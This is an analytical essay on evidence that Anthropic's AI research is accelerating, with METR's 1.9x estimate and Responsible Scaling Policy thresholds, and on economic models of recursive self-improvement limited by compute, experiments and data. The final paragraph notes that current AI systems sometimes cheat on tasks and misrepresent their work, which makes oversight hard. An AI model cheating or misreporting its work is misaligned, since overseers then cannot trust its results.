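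The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It limits this claim to well-specified tasks.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training finished between July and October. thezvi points out that, from public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a step up with the Mythos models. People who judge Anthropic only by its products may therefore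 underestimate how fast it is moving.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in the rate from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. AI still helps mainly by assisting researchers, which fits the R&D Automation Index, on which Claude led only about a quarter of the work. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

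The 80% is much harder to check than the 1.9. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (Rodriguez) summarises part of the argument, which is that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. That is plausible, though continued hiring could also sustain it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user went through the comments of the 11 researchers METR quotes and found that two mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic had redacted, revealing only that it was not AI.

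AI's part also seems to have grown over time. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's AECI trend had already bent upwards by the time of Mythos Preview, and according to hugobowne, the company similarly attributed this to advances by human researchers, not to AI. The bend may therefore have had mostly human causes at the start and mostly AI causes a year later.

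METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In the report's opening, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

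Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. If METR is right about the danger, that last point is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the most important number.

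There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. Its researchers also changed their minds after seeing confidential data, so they were at least not just repeating what they already believed. They had thought a marked speed-up unlikely, since research tends to get harder and progress depends on growth in computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

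METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in the real world.

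### A steeper trend or a single jump

The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other laboratories. A ratio of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one year.

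The figure may fall to 1.4 with other companies' models partly because Anthropic was catching up. A laboratory that starts behind can improve faster than the field for a while, for example by adopting methods that have already worked elsewhere. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which could be another reason its figure is higher. However, the comparison across companies is flawed, because METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models but not its rivals'. The 1.4 is best taken as a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

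Critics have proposed that the data instead reflect a single jump in Anthropic's progress, with the Mythos models. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and then a laboratory trains a much larger model than usual and gains 10 extra points at once. The index rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the normal rate, and by 15 again the next. A straight line drawn through the year of the jump will show an acceleration, even though the research has not become faster.

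Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* considered whether Mythos was a one-off gain from an unusually large amount of training compute. A reader of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos, offered some support for this in a comment, noting that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a smaller size class, continued the old straight trend. If Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up, one might expect the smaller models to have risen above their trend too.

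The later models make a jump without a change in slope hard to defend. METR argues against it in its assessment, and dprkay reached a mixed conclusion after plotting the scores in several ways. A jump with Mythos fits the data well, but only if the slope also steepens to 1.63 times its earlier value. The ratio is 1.69 if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which allows time for the model to affect research. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend is even steeper. dprkay suspects that this is partly because smaller Anthropic models are catching up, since Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos.

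| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other treatments of the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump with Mythos and a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a delay of ten weeks | 1.69 |

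dprkay's charts are a quick exercise with few data points, and Claude Opus 5.5 drew them. They do show that the choice between a jump and a bend changes the size of the acceleration more than its existence. Every estimate in the table is above 1, and most are between 1.4 and 2.

Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the bend. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model well, and the results appear only in models that finish training later, so Mythos can't have caused a bend that began in October 2025. dprkay thinks a bend in early 2026 would make sense if Claude Opus 4.5 had started it, and that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025, but it would mean that the 1.9 figure is an average over a period in which both the pace and its causes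 were changing.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has set a threshold at 2. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for matching safeguards to risks, a model reaches the threshold if it produces a sustained speedup in research, large enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

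Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. It repeated that conclusion in September in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, with an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's assessment followed about six weeks later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

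METR's numbers don't settle whether the true ratio is above 2. The central estimate is 1.9 and the interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the statistics alone leave somewhat less than an even chance that it is. METR's broader judgement of "around twice" is at the threshold of 2.

The cause of the speed-up also matters, because Rodriguez describes the threshold as a speed-up that comes from AI. If AI supplies 80% of the extra pace, an overall rate of 1.9 or 2 would have been about 1.7 or 1.8 with AI's contribution alone, just short of the threshold. If the whole acceleration counts, Cotra's reading is much easier to defend. The speed-up must also be sustained, which is in doubt because the pace reached 2 only in the autumn. On the published evidence, Anthropic is so close to the threshold that the answer depends on small differences in definition. That gives the company good reason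 to put the safeguards in place without waiting for a better estimate.

In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company was below the threshold. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. Outsiders could not easily check the argument because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it depended heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

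The August report had a different fault. METR compared the public version with a private one and with other confidential data, and concluded in a review on 5 November that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This doesn't show that Anthropic set out to mislead anyone, since the higher estimate partly reflects the newest models, which finished training during or after August. But readers of the public report would have come away with too low a figure while the company had better information.

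In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He also noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. To resolve the disagreement with Cotra, Anthropic would have to specify in that analysis whether acceleration from other causes counts, which earlier period is the baseline and how long a doubled pace has to last.

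METR may have more freedom to check the next set of claims. In October, separately from the 11-week assessment, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

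## Whether faster research makes further research faster

Anthropic may be improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, but a laboratory can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Better AI adds to the research effort, which speeds up progress, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, which slows it down. Economists studied this slowdown long before language models existed. Many calculations about recursive self-improvement build on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

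### A growth model for AI research

Applied to AI, the growth model is a single equation:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, or how much a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, S has doubled. R is research effort, which for now means the number of equally able researchers. Both start at 1.

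The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve it further.

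With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows whenever β is above 0. Human research seems to work this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

AI could change this because better software also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory keeps the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S. Putting S in place of R gives:

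growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is called the returns to research effort. In the long run, it is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Small differences in r have large effects over time. The table sets λ to 1 and measures time in units of the first doubling:

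| | β = 0.8, r = 1.25 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 1.25, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 | 10 | 25 |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 7.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

With β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so efficiency would become infinite after 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first doubling. With β at 1.25, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though progress never stops. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

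The infinite result can't be taken literally, because the growth model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Software also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, so its efficiency can only double. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore include the distance to such limits in their calculations. A value of r above 1 means that growth would accelerate for a while, but the equation leaves out factors that determine how long.

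The equation also treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. But a million copies of a weak model might contribute nothing to research, while one much more capable model might find ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on how much research effort an increase in intelligence is worth. If such an increase is worth a lot, r could be much higher than the estimates suggest. But they add that if intelligence is also what research is meant to improve, it has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

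### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The equation then implies:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But the uncertainty was very large, and the range of estimates across the fields included values above and below 1.

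The other method used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (about 3.7-fold), and staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold). Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, so research effort grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15. They put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold a year), which makes r about 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96, just below the threshold.

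Both measures of effort omit a lot of relevant research. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. OpenAI's staff numbers don't include the academics whose ideas the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. The increase in r might be small if ideas from outside the companies rarely work at the scale of the companies' models.

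The growth of software efficiency is even harder to pin down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) remarks that only a handful of people truly understand its significance. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, which differ in the period and the part of training they cover. Dividing each by the same 1.15 shows how much r depends on them:

| Estimate of software progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
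|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, older estimate | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

The lowest estimate implies that growth would fade quickly. The highest, from Epoch AI's article, implies explosive growth, and it isn't obviously less reliable than the others.

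Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same data. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how fast and how far it might go. They say both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

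All these estimates also come from a period in which computing power grew along with staff. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplied, the effective returns could fall by a factor of three, which would put all their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

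Defensible values of r therefore allow either outcome in the worked example. Ho and Whitfill conclude that analysing more historical data would add little. They recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, asked how much each improvement in AI must add to research effort for progress to keep accelerating. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues even when human staff, computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing.

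Their condition multiplies the links in the loop:

returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better software > 1

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The product of these elasticities is how much of an initial improvement returns after one trip around the loop. One small elasticity can keep the product below 1 even if the others are large.

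Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate from the relationship between models' scores and training compute that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

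No study has measured this gain directly, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from Anthropic's survey about Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported a fourfold increase in output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger.

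The calculation is useful because it shows which numbers matter, but its answer is easy to change. Each row below alters one assumption and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 9% | 15% |
| Staff make up only a third of research inputs | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
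| Software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second row reflects the fact that making staff four times as productive does not quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. The survey answers were also probably too high. Both points suggest the loop was weaker than the published estimate.

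The third row, by contrast, gives a reason the 9% may understate the current effect. It is an average over more than a year, but the effect of the next point is what matters now. Early coding agents may have added almost nothing to research while recent ones added a lot, so the average could be below the threshold even if the latest improvements are above it. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

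Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note with the same title as the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say that no reason to expect progress to fizzle out is overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and gives little indication of how long it would stay there.

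### Loops that are partial or run through money

A loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. As the parts it improves most become very efficient, the other parts account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the apples on low branches. The first harvest is large and inexpensive, but running the robot for longer adds few apples because the rest are out of reach. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this model, since the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. A more capable agent might make further gains, though, and The Decoder notes that METR's paper leaves out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude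 Opus 5.

The acceleration might also be narrow, because a feedback loop needs AI to get better at AI research, not at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining progress is more likely in the near term on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A laboratory could then have a feedback loop that had much less effect on the rest of the economy.

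Money could strengthen the loop. More capable models bring in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models more capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, these effects add to the software loop. The software loop is about 0.56 by their published numbers, so the financial loops would have to contribute at least 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. Their conclusion that feedback was too weak applies only to the software loop. They have not estimated the financial contribution, but they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

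### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = (χ × a) / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of the benefit reaches the next model, so the actual gain is 6%. If the same improvement makes further progress 4% harder, the reproduction number is 6% divided by 4%, or 1.5, and the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to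 the next. If it makes progress 8% harder, the number is 0.75 and the effects die out.

This threshold is closely related to the one in the economics paper, but Burtsev also accounts for delay. If the reproduction number were 1.5 and an improvement took six months to affect research, the benefit of a small extra improvement would take at least ten months to double, however many researchers the laboratory hired. Just above the threshold, growth would be even slower and hard to tell from ordinary progress.

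In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A well-funded laboratory with weak feedback can therefore move faster than one whose feedback is strong enough to amplify itself.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that differ only in the strength of the feedback, a. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of task, halfway to a fixed ceiling on capability, and superintelligence four fifths of the way there. The peak reproduction numbers follow from his formula:

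| Feedback strength a | Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far below the threshold makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier, because small gains add up over a long period. Stronger feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence much more than the time before AGI. In every simulation, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, since progress gets harder without limit near the ceiling. A new kind of AI architecture could raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification.

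The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and no data determine how strong the feedback is, how fast progress gets harder or where AGI lies on the scale. The simulations show that plausible-looking assumptions can shorten the transition from decades to months, but they give no reason to prefer one row to another.

His model also suggests that looking at one laboratory alone may be misleading. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each would be below the threshold alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. Improvements could spread between laboratories through published methods, shared tools and staff who change jobs.

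### What the later acceleration changes

METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, after both papers. The assessment weakens the argument that feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but does not disprove it.

The strongest reason to update is that the faster pace has lasted. In the growth model, the effect of a one-off increase in research effort fades because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose a laboratory suddenly doubles its research effort, which then keeps growing at its usual rate. With λ at 1 and Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, progress would be 2 times its normal pace at first, 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Anthropic's pace seems to have increased during 2026, so something probably kept adding to its research effort.

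AI is a good candidate for the cause, but its contribution need not come from a self-sustaining loop. Models also improve because laboratories train them with more computing power each year, and better models help researchers more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not ordinary growth. The economists' definition would exclude both by holding compute constant. Nobody has observed what would happen to Anthropic's progress if it stopped adding chips and staff.

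The newer, informal staff estimates are also inconclusive. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October. Under the economists' assumptions, that threefold increase would meet the 15% condition only if the models had improved by about seven ECI points or fewer between March and October, a little under half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

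Burtsev's threshold is unaffected, because he never estimated which side of it AI research is on and argues that a capability trend alone can't show this. Researchers would have to measure whether each generation of AI contributes more to the next, and how much harder the remaining problems have become. Srikanth and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in their ignition test, without a clear result.

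Outside researchers also lack basic data on how much AI labour goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI agents. OpenAI did report in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew much faster as a result, progress could accelerate even with lower returns to research, because the laboratory would be putting in far more effort.

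## Limits set by computing power, experiments and hardware

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI has made them 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company's models may improve only twice as fast, because speeding up one part of a process does not speed up the others.

### Why the slow parts matter most

Suppose 80% of research time becomes ten times faster. In a project of 100 days, 80 days of work now take 8, and the other 20 days stay the same. The project takes 28 days, so it is 3.6 times faster. The part that hasn't changed also sets a ceiling:

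| Share of time that speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole | Ceiling, if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 55% | 12 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 55% | 24 times | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |

The 55% share is hypothetical, chosen to make Anthropic's two figures consistent. If it were right, doubling staff productivity again would make little difference, and further gains would have to come from the other 45%.

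*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The estimate predates METR's assessment of Anthropic and its numbers are probably out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

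The calculation can be too pessimistic, though, because it keeps the shares fixed. Researchers who save time on coding can spend it on whatever is holding them up. In Kwa's analysis, if research needs coding and other work in fairly fixed proportions, the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies that coding itself became at least 23 times as fast. Researchers would then be spending only about a third as much time on it as before.

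AI can also learn to do more of the slow work. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each advance in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the unchanged share in the example fell from 20% to 10%, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 10. But the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, which more capable AI can't remove just by taking over people's tasks.

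### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, meaning that a shortage of either limits total output.

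The standard formula combines the two inputs into effective research effort:

effort = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is computing power for research, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table keeps computing power fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and adds labour:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
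|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

The 100-day project is a special case. With σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.2, ten times the labour gives exactly the same 3.6.

Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion on existing chips depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate as long as returns to research effort are high enough. If σ is below 1, adding labour eventually stops helping, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

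They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using raw computing power as the input, they found a σ of 2.58. At that value, laboratories use about 28% more computing power per employee when researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

But a given amount of computing power may support less research as a laboratory's models grow. If a laboratory has ten times as much computing power for research but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.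 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the price of raw computing power fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. Judging by the first price, they seem to have switched to a cheaper input, but judging by the second, they kept buying an input that they couldn't do without.

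Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but both results could be distorted if it changed over time. The assumption is especially problematic for the near-frontier estimate because it fixes the number of experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The formula could then fit well regardless of what laboratories actually did.

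The estimate for raw computing power isn't robust either. Calculating computing prices differently lowered it from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89), although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

### Computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly produce the weights of a public model.

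If the 10% had been a single run, the rest would have been enough for nine experiments of the same size, or 9,000 experiments a thousandth as large. AI could supply far more researchers than those experiments would occupy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI researcher would need about 500,000 for a day's work. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Even with 2 million researchers, there would be only one of the 9,000 smaller experiments for every 222 researchers.

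One reply is that experiments can be much smaller. Laboratories already use very small models to predict how larger ones will behave, and more research could improve the predictions. But some ideas bring large gains only at scale, so a small experiment could lead researchers to reject a good idea. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives large gains over older designs when training uses a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains otherwise.

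Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this. The economists also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because laboratories kept building larger models. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers might look for different algorithms.

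AI could also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If 5% of the ideas a laboratory tests succeed, perfect predictions would reduce the computing power it needs by a factor of 20, but the laboratory could make that gain only once.

More efficient algorithms are a third way to get more out of limited computing power, since they let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that these algorithms also let the laboratory train a better frontier model on those chips. If experiments have to grow in step with frontier models, the laboratory can run no more of them than before, but if small experiments remain informative, the number grows with every gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't show which is true.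 Laboratories could find out by checking how often results from small experiments hold up in large models, and how that changes as the difference in size grows.

### Training time and data

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each run takes three months and each model helps to prepare the next, at most four models can be trained in a year, even if all the other work is instantaneous. Progress could still speed up if each model were a larger improvement than the last.

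Laboratories can shorten the cycle by improving the same pretrained model repeatedly through later training. They can also make training more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took three months to train can be matched in one month a year later. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which suggests that laboratories have so far used such gains mainly to build better models rather than to shorten training.

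A laboratory can finish training new models less than three months apart. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The runs may have overlapped or been short. Overlapping runs produce models more often, but they contribute less to recursive self-improvement because a new model can't help design a run that has already started.

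Data could run short before training time does. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are more capable than they are. Better algorithms might help, but researchers disagree about how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, and another that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress really comes from better data.

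The usual reply to concerns about a data shortage is that models can generate their own data. Genewein and colleagues think that training on a model's own interactions with simulations and the real world may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. Such training works best when results can be checked quickly, as in much of AI research, where agents can change some training code, run it and measure the effect. In biology, checking a result often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. The data shortage therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop AI from improving at AI research.

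### Results that people have to check

Suppose agents produce results that would each have taken a researcher 40 hours, and the researcher needs two hours to check each one. The researcher's output can then rise by at most a factor of 20, however fast the agents are. If half the results fail the check, the limit is 10. That failure rate is plausible, since METR found that maintainers would reject about half of agents' code fixes that pass the tests.

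A laboratory could check only a sample of the results, or have AI check them. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and they note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

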